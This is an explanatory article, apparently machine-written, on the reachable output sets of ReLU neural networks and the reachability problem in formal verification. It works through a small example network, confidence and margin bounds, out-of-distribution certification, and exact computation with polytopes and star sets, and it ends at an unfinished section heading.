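# Reachable output sets of neural networks and the reachability problem

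## What is the reachable output set of a neural network?

The reachable output set of a neural network is the set of all outputs the network can produce when its input ranges over a chosen region. For example, an image classifier turns a photograph into a list of scores, one for each label. If every pixel may be slightly brighter or darker, the input region contains infinitely many photographs, and the reachable output set contains the score lists the classifier produces for them. The reachability problem is to work out what that set contains or, more often, how high or low one of the scores can go within it.

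The term "reachability" comes from the analysis of ordinary software, where reachability analysis is used to check whether a program can get from its permitted starting states to some other state, usually one that represents a bug. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, applied the idea to networks by treating the inputs under study as the starting states and checking whether any of them leads to an output in some unwanted set. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that reachability in a program depends on how long a path one has to follow, whereas a network has a fixed number of layers and the difficulty comes from the width of the continuous space it acts on.

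### Networks and input regions

A feedforward network is a chain of layers without loops. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function σ. The layer takes a vector x to σ(Ax + b), and the result is the input of the next layer. The step Ax + b is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and a chain of affine steps only ever amounts to one affine step. Everything more interesting comes from σ. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each number separately: positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero. A unit is active when its z is positive and inactive otherwise. (Sälzer and Lange count z = 0 as active. Nothing hangs on it, since the unit's output is 0 there either way.)

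Training chooses the weights and biases. Afterwards they stay put, and the network is simply a function f from lists of input numbers to lists of output numbers. In a classifier the outputs are the logits y1, …, ym, one raw score per label, and the label with the highest logit wins. Many classifiers add a last step, softmax, which turns logits into confidences. The confidence of label i is

e^(yi) / (e^(y1) + … + e^(ym)),

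so the confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The input region X is the set of inputs under study. The simplest kind is a box, which sets a lower and upper limit on each input number. A polytope is a more general kind, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Very often X is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of a chosen input x0, and its shape depends on the distance measure. Under the L∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single input number, so the ball is a box. For an image, this means each pixel may change by up to ε. Under L1, distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the ball is a polytope (a diamond in two dimensions). Under L2, which is ordinary Euclidean distance, the ball is round, and finitely many linear inequalities cannot describe it exactly. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong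 and colleagues (2020) attribute the popularity of L∞ and L1 to the linear constraints they produce.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, two ReLU units and two logits:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y1 = h1 + h2 + 1
y2 = h1 − h2

Let X be the square in which x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1, which is the L∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin.

At the input (0.5, 0.25), the two sums are 0.75 and 0.25, so both units are active and the logits are 2 and 0.5. Softmax gives label 1 a confidence of about 0.82. At (0, 1), the sums are 1 and −1, so only the first unit is active. The logits are 2 and 1, and label 1 gets a confidence of about 0.73. At (−0.5, 0), both units are inactive and the logits are 1 and 0. The confidence is again about 0.73 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

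An input's activation pattern is the set of units that are active for that input. Here h1 switches between inactive and active at the line x1 + x2 = 0, and h2 at the line x1 − x2 = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangles that meet at the center.

| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Triangle | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | right | 2·x1 + 1 | 2·x2 |
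| active | inactive | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | top | x1 + x2 + 1 | x1 + x2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | bottom | x1 − x2 + 1 | x2 − x1 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | left | 1 | 0 |

Once the pattern is known, every max(0, z) is either z or 0, so the network is affine on the inputs that share that pattern. Each triangle is therefore a linear region of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) collects six different definitions of "linear region" from the literature, and uses "activation region" for a set of inputs that share a pattern.

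Two units allow at most four patterns, and n units allow at most 2^n. How many occur depends on the weights and on X. On the smaller box where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, both units are active throughout, so the network is a single affine function.

### The set, and what testing leaves out

With f and X fixed, the definition takes one line:

Reach(f, X) = {f(x) : x in X}.

The notation follows *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018); other authors write f(X). An output belongs to the set exactly when some input in X produces it.

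Running a network on many inputs finds members of its reachable output set, but it cannot show that any output is outside the set. A box of inputs contains infinitely many points, so any finite number of tests leaves nearly all of them untried. Even at a computer's finite precision, there can still be too many inputs to test. For example, if each pixel in a 28 by 28 grey image can stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374.

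One might still hope that the untried inputs behave like the tried ones. Bollig's notes contain a small network, with two inputs and three ReLU units, on which this hope fails. Its output is

0.24·ReLU(0.33·x1 + 0.2·x2) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1·x1 + 1.13·x2) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2) + 0.07.

For the input (3, 2) this gives 3.049, for (4, 9) it gives 9.026, and for (4, 93) it gives 92.79. Each output is close to the larger of the two inputs. But at (−3, −2) all three units are inactive and the output is 0.07, not close to −2. The output never falls below 0.07 for any input, since ReLU terms cannot be negative and their weights here are positive. Deriving this bound from the formula is a simple example of reachability analysis, because the result covers every input at once. A tester who tried only positive inputs would probably guess that the network computes the larger input with a small error,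 and would have no hint of the bound.

Samples show only that certain outputs occur. To infer anything about the untried inputs, we need an assumption, such as a limit on how fast the output can change.

### Three problems under one name

Authors who write about "the reachability problem" may mean any of three tasks.

The most ambitious is to compute Reach(f, X) itself, for example as a list of polytopes. Huang and colleagues call this output reachability.

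Huang and colleagues use the term "a reachability problem" for a simpler task, which is to find the greatest or least value of one output over X, such as the highest confidence that the network can give a certain label. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) generalizes this to finding the lower and upper bounds of o(f(x)) on X, up to a chosen error. Here o is any function of the outputs that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in its argument. If o picks out a single output, the answer is that output's range. Because f and o are continuous and a box is in one piece, every value between the two extremes is reachable, so two numbers describe the whole range.

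Sälzer and Lange define the reachability problem differently, as a yes-or-no question they call REACH. Given a network, a set X of valid inputs and a set Y of valid outputs, is there an input in X whose output lies in Y? Lomuscio and Maganti define it the same way, and current tools are mostly given the question in this form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the field's annual contest, in which each specification describes a counterexample to the property being checked. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description, and refutes it by producing one that does.

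The three tasks are closely related. Knowing the set is enough, in principle, to answer the other two. A method for the yes-or-no question can also find extreme values to any accuracy. For example, one can ask whether a logit can exceed 10, ask about 5 if it cannot, and keep halving the interval that must contain the greatest value. The differences still matter when comparing results, because a theorem about the difficulty of REACH does not directly apply to computing the set, and a tool that answers yes or no need not report a range. In what follows, "the reachability problem" means finding the greatest or least value of one output, or of one function of the outputs. The yes-or-no question is called its decision version, and computing the set is called simply that.

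In control theory, "reachable set" has an older meaning, the set of states that a dynamical system can get into from its initial conditions under the permitted controls and disturbances. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses the term this way. When a network steers such a system, its output changes the state, and the new state becomes its next input. This cycle repeats many times. Kaulen and colleagues' report distinguishes this closed-loop setting, for instance a car that must keep a safe distance for some length of time, from the competition's open-loop setting, where the input passes through the network once. Usage still varies. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) calls the one-pass question "verification" and keeps "reachability" for a network that runs repeatedly on its own output. The question here concerns only the one-pass setting.

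### Lying inside a set and being equal to it

Most properties people want to prove have the form "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y". *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) calls adversarial robustness perhaps the most famous of these. For robustness, X is a small ball around some input x0, and Y contains every list of logits in which the original label still comes first. The property is that Reach(f, X) lies inside Y, which is the negation of the decision version applied to outputs outside Y. It holds exactly when no input in X gives such an output, so a single counterexample refutes it.

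Equality is a much stronger condition. Huang and colleagues define the "verification of output reachability" as determining whether Reach(f, X) = Y, which also requires every point of Y to be the output of some input in X. In the small network above, h1 and h2 are never negative, so neither is y1, and the reachable output set lies inside the half-plane y1 ≥ 0. It does not equal that half-plane, which is unbounded while X is bounded.

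Requiring the outputs to fill Y also changes the logical form of the problem. A single input can refute containment, but to refute the claim that the outputs fill Y, one must name a point of Y and show that no input in X leads to it, which means accounting for all of X. In Bollig's specification language, reachability formulas need only "there exists", whereas the statement that a network reaches every possible output needs "for every output there exists an input". *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) studies this last property, surjectivity, and leaves open how hard it is to decide for networks with two or more outputs. For safety, containment is usually enough, because it doesn't matter if some harmless output never occurs.

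### Soundness, completeness and enclosures

A verification method returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown" for a containment question. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. Termination, a separate property, means that the method finishes after finitely many steps. A method with all three properties always gives the right answer. In practice, "complete" means complete given enough time, as in the PyRAT team's description of its tool in the competition report, so a complete method can still reach its time limit without giving an answer.

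*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes soundness as the most important way to classify verification algorithms from a safety perspective. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always printed "unknown" would be sound. Testing has the opposite problem. Someone who tries a million inputs, finds no fault and declares that the property holds is using an unsound method, even if the conclusion is a sensible bet.

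Many sound methods compute an enclosure of Reach(f, X), a set certain to contain it (also called an over-approximation), rather than Reach(f, X) itself. Huang and colleagues consider convex enclosures, for which the ideal is the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all the outputs. Confidences always lie between 0 and 1, so finding some enclosure is trivial, and the difficulty is in finding a tight one. If an enclosure lies inside Y, then so does the reachable output set, and the property holds. If the enclosure extends outside Y, the property may still hold, because the part outside may contain no outputs that the network can produce. A method that stops there must either answer "unknown" or answer "violated" and sometimes be wrong, and it is incomplete by Liu and colleagues' definition in both cases.

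*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) expresses soundness and completeness as two directions of set inclusion. A computed set is sound if it contains f(x) for every x in X, and complete if every point in it is f(x) for some x in X. The exact reachable output set is both sound and complete, while an enclosure only has to be sound. A collection of test outputs is guaranteed only to be complete, so it may omit the output that matters.

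## Why do the greatest and least values of one output matter?

Many practical questions about a network concern a single output, such as how confident a classifier can become or how far a controller can turn a steering wheel. When the inputs form a box, the output's least and greatest values determine its whole range, but this is not true of every input region.

### Two numbers and everything between them

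If the input region X is closed (it contains its own boundary) and bounded, a continuous output has a least and a greatest value on X, and some inputs in X produce them. If X is also connected (in one piece), the output takes every value in between, so its range is the whole interval from the least value to the greatest. When X is a box, a straight line from an input that gives the least value to one that gives the greatest stays inside the box. The output changes without jumps along this line, so it passes through every value between the two. In the small network from the previous section, y1 has least value 1 and greatest value 3 on the square, so its range is [1, 3].

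Each condition matters. If the square excludes its right edge, y1 gets arbitrarily close to 3 but never reaches it. If X is unbounded, y1 may have no greatest value. For example, along the line x2 = 0, y1 equals 2·x1 + 1 for positive x1, so it grows without limit as x1 increases.

When X is disconnected, the extremes still exist but there can be gaps between them. Suppose X consists of two small boxes, where x1 runs from −1 to −0.5 in the left box and from 0.5 to 1 in the right box, and x2 runs from −0.25 to 0.25 in both. In the left box both units are inactive and y1 is always 1. In the right box both are active and y1 runs from 2 to 3. The extremes are 1 and 3, as before, yet no input in X gives 1.5. Gaps like this can arise whenever an input is categorical. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) considers networks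 with some categorical inputs. Digital images have the same problem on a finer scale, because their pixels take whole-number brightness levels. The gaps don't affect a proof that y1 never exceeds 3, but showing that y1 takes a particular value between the extremes requires treating each piece of X separately.

### One problem with several uses

Ruan and colleagues bound o(f(x)), where o is a chosen function of the outputs, by an interval [l, u] whose ends may lie outside the true extremes by at most a tolerance ε. They state that every value between l and u is reachable. Strictly, this is guaranteed only between the true extremes, so a value within ε of l or u may be unreachable.

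The function o can be a single logit or confidence, but other choices of o are useful for other questions. To check whether a label can change, let j be the label that the network gives to some input x in X, and let o be the highest confidence among the other labels minus the confidence of j. If the greatest value of o on X is negative, the network gives every input in X the label j. If it is exactly zero, there may be a tie. Ruan and colleagues put the error of this decision at 2ε, so a computed bound very close to zero doesn't establish whether the label can change.

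They also use the width u − l to compare robustness. Of two networks for the same task, the one with the narrower range on X counts as more robust, and they compare two regions for a single network in the same way. In the right-hand box above, the small network's confidence in label 1 ranges from 0.818 to 0.971, a width of about 0.15. In the left-hand box it is 0.731 throughout, a width of zero. By this definition the network is more robust on the left, even though it is less confident at every point there, because the width measures only how much the confidence varies, not how high it is or whether the label is right.

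A narrower version of the problem allows only weighted sums of the outputs. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) solves this version. It covers single logits and margins (one label's logit minus another's, with weights 1 and −1), but not confidences, because softmax is not linear.

### Logit, margin and confidence

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(yi) gives the confidence of label i in terms of margins alone:

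1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−(yi − yj)) over all other labels j).

With two labels there is only one margin, and a larger margin always means a larger confidence in label 1. In the small network the margin is

y1 − y2 = (h1 + h2 + 1) − (h1 − h2) = 1 + 2·h2.

On the square, h2 ranges from 0 to 2, so the margin ranges from 1 to 5. The network therefore assigns label 1 to every point in the square, with a confidence between 0.731 and 0.993.

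| Input | y1 | y2 | Margin y1 − y2 | Confidence in label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.953 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0.993 |

The logit y1 is a poor measure of the confidence. At (1, 1), y1 is at its greatest while the confidence is at its lowest. Along the right edge of the square, y1 stays at 3 while the confidence takes every value in its range.

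The ranges of both logits are not enough either. On the square, y1 lies in [1, 3] and y2 in [−2, 2]. These ranges are exact, but they allow y1 = 1 together with y2 = 2, which would give a margin of −1 and so label 2. No input produces that pair, because y2 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where y1 is 3.

The small network is a counterexample to a claim in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which introduced SHERLOCK, a tool for computing output ranges. The paper takes the product of the logit ranges, meaning every combination of one value from each range. It states that a label is possible if and only if the product contains a combination in which that label's logit is at least as large as all the others. If there is no such combination, the label is impossible, because the logits of any input with that label would form one. But finding such a combination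 doesn't prove that the label occurs. In the small network, the product contains one for label 2, which the network never outputs.

In their own demonstration, they trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Then they took an image of a 5 and varied a block of 5 by 10 pixels in its top left corner. SHERLOCK calculated that the logit for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4 and that no other logit could exceed 5.71. These ranges don't overlap, so the logit for 5 is the largest for every setting of those pixels, however the logits vary together.

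Separate ranges for the logits also give a lower bound on confidence. It is calculated by setting the label's logit to its lower bound and all the others to their upper bounds, then applying softmax. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses this method to bound a network's loss. For the image of the 5, the method gives a confidence of at least 0.96. For the small network, it gives a lower bound of 0.269, although the true minimum is 0.731.

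Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, proved that when each score has its own independent range, the greatest and least values of any weighted sum of softmax outputs occur at corners of the box of scores. If all the scores but one are fixed, increasing the remaining one moves the sum in a single direction, so that score can always be moved to one end of its range without making the sum less extreme. Their work concerns softmax inside transformers, but this part of the argument depends only on softmax. A tighter bound therefore has to use more information than the separate ranges, such as how the scores vary together. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such information by tracking the differences between scores directly. It also points out that these differences alone are enough to certify which score comes first, without bounding softmax.

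For questions about labels, the margin is usually the right thing to bound. The confidence itself matters when someone acts on it, for example by sending every case below 90% to a human. Athavale and colleagues verify a robustness property that depends on confidence. Across the whole input space, nearby inputs must share a label if the network's confidence in at least one of them is above a threshold. Without the threshold, the property would fail at every decision boundary, because there are inputs just on either side of it. To check the property, they had to approximate softmax, which the leading verification tools did not support at the time. By repeating the check in a binary search, they can find the lowest threshold at which the property holds.

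### Confidence ranges for handwritten digits

Some of the earliest computed confidence ranges come from Ruan and colleagues' 2018 experiments on MNIST. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and trained seven networks with between 5 and 19 layers, whose test accuracy ranged from 95% to 99%. They picked 20 images at random, two for each digit, and chose four groups of eight pixels by hand. In each analysis, the eight pixels of one group could take any brightness from black to white, while the other 188 stayed fixed. Their tool, DeepGO, computed the range of the confidence with a tolerance of 0.05. It relies on a Lipschitz constant.

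In one case, the shallowest network labeled an image of a 0 correctly with 99.95% confidence. When the eight pixels were allowed to vary, its confidence in that label ranged from 74.36% to 99.98%. Since the confidences add up to 100%, no other label could have more than 25.64%, so the label could not change. Even with a tolerance of five percentage points, the lower end stays well above 50%.

The same argument shows that any classifier keeps its label if its confidence in that label stays above one half. But with ten labels, a label can win with a confidence only slightly above 10%, so a least value below one half doesn't show whether the label can change.

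For an image of a 9 and another group of pixels, one network's confidence in the 9 stayed between 94.2% and 100%, while the deepest network's ranged from 1.8% to 100%. At its lowest confidence in the 9, the deepest network classified the image as an 8. All seven networks do well on ordinary test images, so test accuracy is a poor guide to how far their confidence can fall. None of them was safe for every image and every group of pixels.

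These results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover 20 tiny images and changes to 8 of their 196 pixels, in places the experimenters chose. But they show that a range is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, since two networks can both fail a robustness check, one narrowly and the other by dropping to 1.8%.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another concern is that confidence might rise too high for an input that belongs to none of the classes. A digit classifier has to choose a digit even when it receives a photograph of a dog, and low confidence is then the only sign in its output that the input is not a digit.

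Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, a ReLU network's confidence in some label tends to 1. The network has finitely many linear regions and each is convex, so a ray that goes out far enough eventually stays in one region. Within that region every logit is affine, so the margins between logits grow in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns growing margins into near certainty.

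The theorem requires that no two labels have logits with the same slope in any linear region. The small network violates this condition. Its four triangles become unbounded wedges when the input range is extended to the whole plane. In the right and lower wedges, the margin grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. In the left and upper wedges, y1 and y2 have the same slope, so the confidence stays at 0.731 however far out the input lies. Hein and colleagues consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, which seems fair, since the weights here were picked for easy arithmetic.

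The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an input can't move infinitely far out. The maximum confidence has to be computed for each region instead. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, and during training they searched around each one for the most confident nearby input. This lowered confidence on unrelated images too. But a search can miss the most confident input, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on every nearby input.

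Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, replaced the search with a proven upper limit. For every pair of labels k and l they compute an upper bound d(k, l) on the margin yk − yl over an L∞ ball around the image. The confidence anywhere in the ball is then at most the largest value, over all labels k, of

1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−d(k, l)) over all other labels l).

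To bound a margin, they subtract the two labels' weights and then apply lower and upper limits on the units in the last hidden layer. In the small network, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 2. Subtracting the weights removes h1 and leaves 1 + 2·h2, which lies in [1, 5]. This crude calculation gives the exact range of the margin, which could not be obtained from the exact ranges of the separate logits. With more than two labels, the formula can overestimate because the margins need not all be greatest at the same input.

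Their training method, called GOOD, lowers these upper limits on a large collection of miscellaneous photographs. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showed it a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of them. The network's confidence in any class was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of the original in each pixel. With ten classes, the highest confidence cannot be lower than 10%. The network's accuracy on the ordinary task was 90.1%, the same as with normal training.

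The chimpanzee is a favourable example. A broader measure is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than the proven upper limit for a random unfamiliar one. When the familiar images were house numbers, this chance was 97% or more for all four unfamiliar sets in the main comparison. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from the closely related CIFAR-100, it was only 42%.

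A network trained on MNIST digits had a mean confidence of 27.1% on handwritten letters, compared with 91.5% after normal training. This is a large improvement, but it is an average over unaltered letters, not a bound. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness scale, the guaranteed figure for letters fell to 3.3%, so the proof guarantees almost nothing about them.

A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), guarantees limits on confidence near unfamiliar images and also prevents overconfidence far from the training data, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that small changes lower a network's confidence more easily on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and they use the drop to tell the two apart.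 So the least confidence near an input is useful as well as the greatest, though their method gives no guarantees. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) instead measures how far an input lies from its nearest training example in the network's internal representation. Its guarantee covers deliberately altered inputs if the alteration is large enough.

### Limits on a controller's output

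In a controller, the output is a command, such as a steering angle or a throttle setting, so its extremes have direct physical effects. Dutta and colleagues describe a command that locks a robotic arm and one that pushes a car's throttle beyond its rated limit. A monitor could catch these commands while the machine is running, but monitoring takes computing time and may leave no graceful way to recover. Computing the output's range reveals the problem at the design stage.

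One test of SHERLOCK used a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 200 units, trained to imitate a conventional controller for a simulated nonlinear system. For all states with coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5, SHERLOCK found that the command lies between −2.68772 and 3.00263, with a tolerance of 0.001. Suppose that the motor accepts only commands between −3 and 3. The upper end exceeds the limit by 0.00263, which is more than the tolerance, so some state in this region leads to an unacceptable command. If the tolerance were larger than the excess, we couldn't tell whether such a state exists. The range does not show that the controller keeps the system stable, because stability depends on what happens over many steps.

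Strong and colleagues make a similar point about precision. If we know only that a self-driving car's most extreme steering angle is somewhere between −40 and 80 degrees, we can conclude very little about how the car will behave. They want to answer questions such as how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if every pixel of the camera image had an error of up to 5%.

### Confidence bounds and calibration

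A confidence of 90% means a 90% chance of being right only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. A bound on confidence cannot establish that a network is well calibrated. Even if the confidence is proven to stay between 0.90 and 0.95 near each of a thousand images, the network may still misclassify half of them.

In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) call the two kinds of bound fundamentally different, since one concerns a single input and the other a whole set of predictions. They also showed that calibration can worsen even when predicted labels stay the same. Altering ImageNet photographs by at most 2/255, without changing any predicted label, raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.70% to 47.23%.

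Bounds on individual confidences are still useful here. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a prediction's confidence and its correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Emde and colleagues prove that, if no label can change, the score reaches its exact maximum for the given confidence ranges when every correct prediction has its least confidence and every wrong one its greatest. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is harder to maximize, because the usual estimate sorts predictions into bins by confidence and a small change can move a prediction into another bin. They give only an approximate bound for this gap.

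*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to 11 medical image tasks. Its calibration bound for each bin is the sum of the gap measured on clean data, an allowance for sampling error, and a limit on how far confidence can move when the image changes. The paper estimates this limit from the slope of the confidence at each image, which is convenient, but the confidence can move further than the estimate. In the small network, for example, both units are inactive at (−0.05, 0) and the slope is zero, so the estimate allows no change. Yet at (0.05, 0), only 0.1 away, the confidence has risen from 0.731 to 0.750. In tests with vision transformers, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins on data similar to that used to compute it. With a different type of network and shifted data, it held for as few as 23%.

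## How is the exact output set of a ReLU network computed?

When the input region is a polytope, the reachable output set of a ReLU network is a finite union of polytopes. An algorithm can compute this union by passing the input polytope through the network layer by layer and splitting it wherever a unit switches between inactive and active. The result is exact, but the number of pieces can become very large.

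### Why the set is a union of polytopes

Start with a polytope of inputs to the first layer.

1. Apply the affine step z = Ax + b. The result is a polytope, because every point of the original is a weighted average of its corners, and an affine map takes it to the same weighted average of the mapped corners.
2. Pick one unit, with input zi, and cut the polytope along zi = 0. Each side satisfies one extra linear inequality, so it is again a polytope, or else empty.
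3. On the side where zi ≤ 0, set zi to zero. This is another affine map, so the result is still a polytope. On the side where zi ≥ 0, ReLU changes nothing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the layer's other units, on every piece. Then treat each piece as an input polytope for the next layer.

An output layer without ReLU needs only the first step. Every step replaces a set with exactly the points that the network computes from it, so the final union is exactly the set of reachable outputs. Each cut splits a polytope into at most two, so a network with n ReLU units gives at most 2^n polytopes.

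Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) proved this result in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* and turned the proof into an algorithm, now known as ExactReach. Their derivation includes the third step, setting the inactive values to zero, but their final formula for layers with both active and inactive units mistakenly omits it. At the input (−1, 1) in the small network, the formula would use z2 = −2 instead of h2 = 0 and give y1 = −1, although y1 is never less than 1.

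*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) obtains the union without going layer by layer. If we fix the activation pattern of the whole network, every ReLU becomes a linear equation and a linear inequality. An active unit's output equals its input, which is at least zero. An inactive unit's output is zero, and its input is at most zero. All the inputs, intermediate values and outputs that fit the pattern form a single polytope, and projecting it onto the output coordinates gives the polytope of outputs for that pattern. The union of these output polytopes over all patterns is the reachable output set.

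### The pieces of the small network

In the small network, the affine step z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 maps the square to a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 divide the diamond into four triangles, one for each activation pattern, and ReLU then flattens three of them.

| h1 | h2 | Corners in (z1, z2) | Corners in (h1, h2) | Corners in (y1, y2) | Output piece |
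|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 0), (3, 2), (3, −2) | triangle |
| active | inactive | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) | (0, 0), (2, 0) | (1, 0), (3, 2) | segment |
| inactive | active | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 0), (0, 2) | (1, 0), (3, −2) | segment |
| inactive | inactive | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | point |

The two segments are sides of the output triangle and the point is one of its corners, so the reachable output set is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 2) and (3, −2). The triangle has area 4, and the box formed by the separate ranges of the logits, [1, 3] and [−2, 2], has area 8, so half of the box is unreachable. The unreachable half includes the pair y1 = 1 and y2 = 2, which made label 2 look possible when only the separate ranges were known.

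This union is convex, but many are not. If the input region is only the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1), the outputs form a V with its corner at (1, 0) and its ends at (2, 1) and (2, −1).

### From inequalities to star sets

ExactReach describes each polytope by a list of linear inequalities. Cutting the polytope adds one inequality to the list. The algorithm checks whether a piece is empty using linear programming (LP), a standard technique for maximizing or minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities, or for showing that no point satisfies them.

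The affine maps are harder. If a map is invertible, the algorithm can rewrite the inequalities in the new variables. But setting a coordinate to zero isn't invertible, and neither is a layer with fewer units than inputs. For these maps, the algorithm usually lists the polytope's corners, maps them, and works out which inequalities describe the new shape. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) attribute much of the method's slowness to this switching between inequalities and corners in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*. A box with five inputs has 10 inequalities and 32 corners, while the box for a 28 by 28 image has 1,568 inequalities and 2^784 corners.

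A star set avoids the conversion. It consists of a center c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients α1, …, αm. The star represents all the points

c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm

whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, set out the rules for calculating with stars:

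- An affine map Ax + b changes the center to Ac + b and each basis vector vj to Avj. The inequalities stay the same.
- A cut along zi = 0 adds one inequality on the coefficients, because zi is an affine function of them.
- Setting zi to zero replaces the i-th entry of the center and of every basis vector with zero.

An affine map therefore takes only a few matrix multiplications, whether or not it is invertible. Before each potential cut, the algorithm uses linear programming to find the minimum and maximum of zi. If zi cannot be negative, the algorithm leaves the star unchanged. If zi cannot be positive, it sets the i-th entries to zero. It makes two copies of the star only if zi can take both signs, and adds a different inequality to each copy.

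For the small network, the first star has center (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1, so α1 and α2 are x1 and x2. The first affine step changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first unit's input is α1 + α2, which ranges from −2 to 2, so the star splits. In the copy where the unit is inactive, the basis vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1). After the second unit and the output layer, the star for the pattern with both units active has center (1, 0) and basis vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), with the extra inequalities α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and α1 − α2 ≥ 0. This star represents the output triangle and gives the same formulas as before, y1 = 2·x1 + 1 and y2 = 2·x2.

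The same procedure works for other activation functions made of straight pieces. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, Antal and colleagues multiply the i-th entries by that constant. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) extends stars to image networks by using whole images as the center and basis vectors. Convolutions are affine, so they take no more computation than any other affine map. Max pooling, which keeps the brightest pixel of each small block, requires a split whenever more than one pixel could be the brightest. At 0.01 seconds per LP, finding the exact range of every value in a 224 by 224 image with 32 channels would take about ten hours, so the algorithm first computes rough ranges and solves LPs only where these are not enough.

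### How many pieces there are

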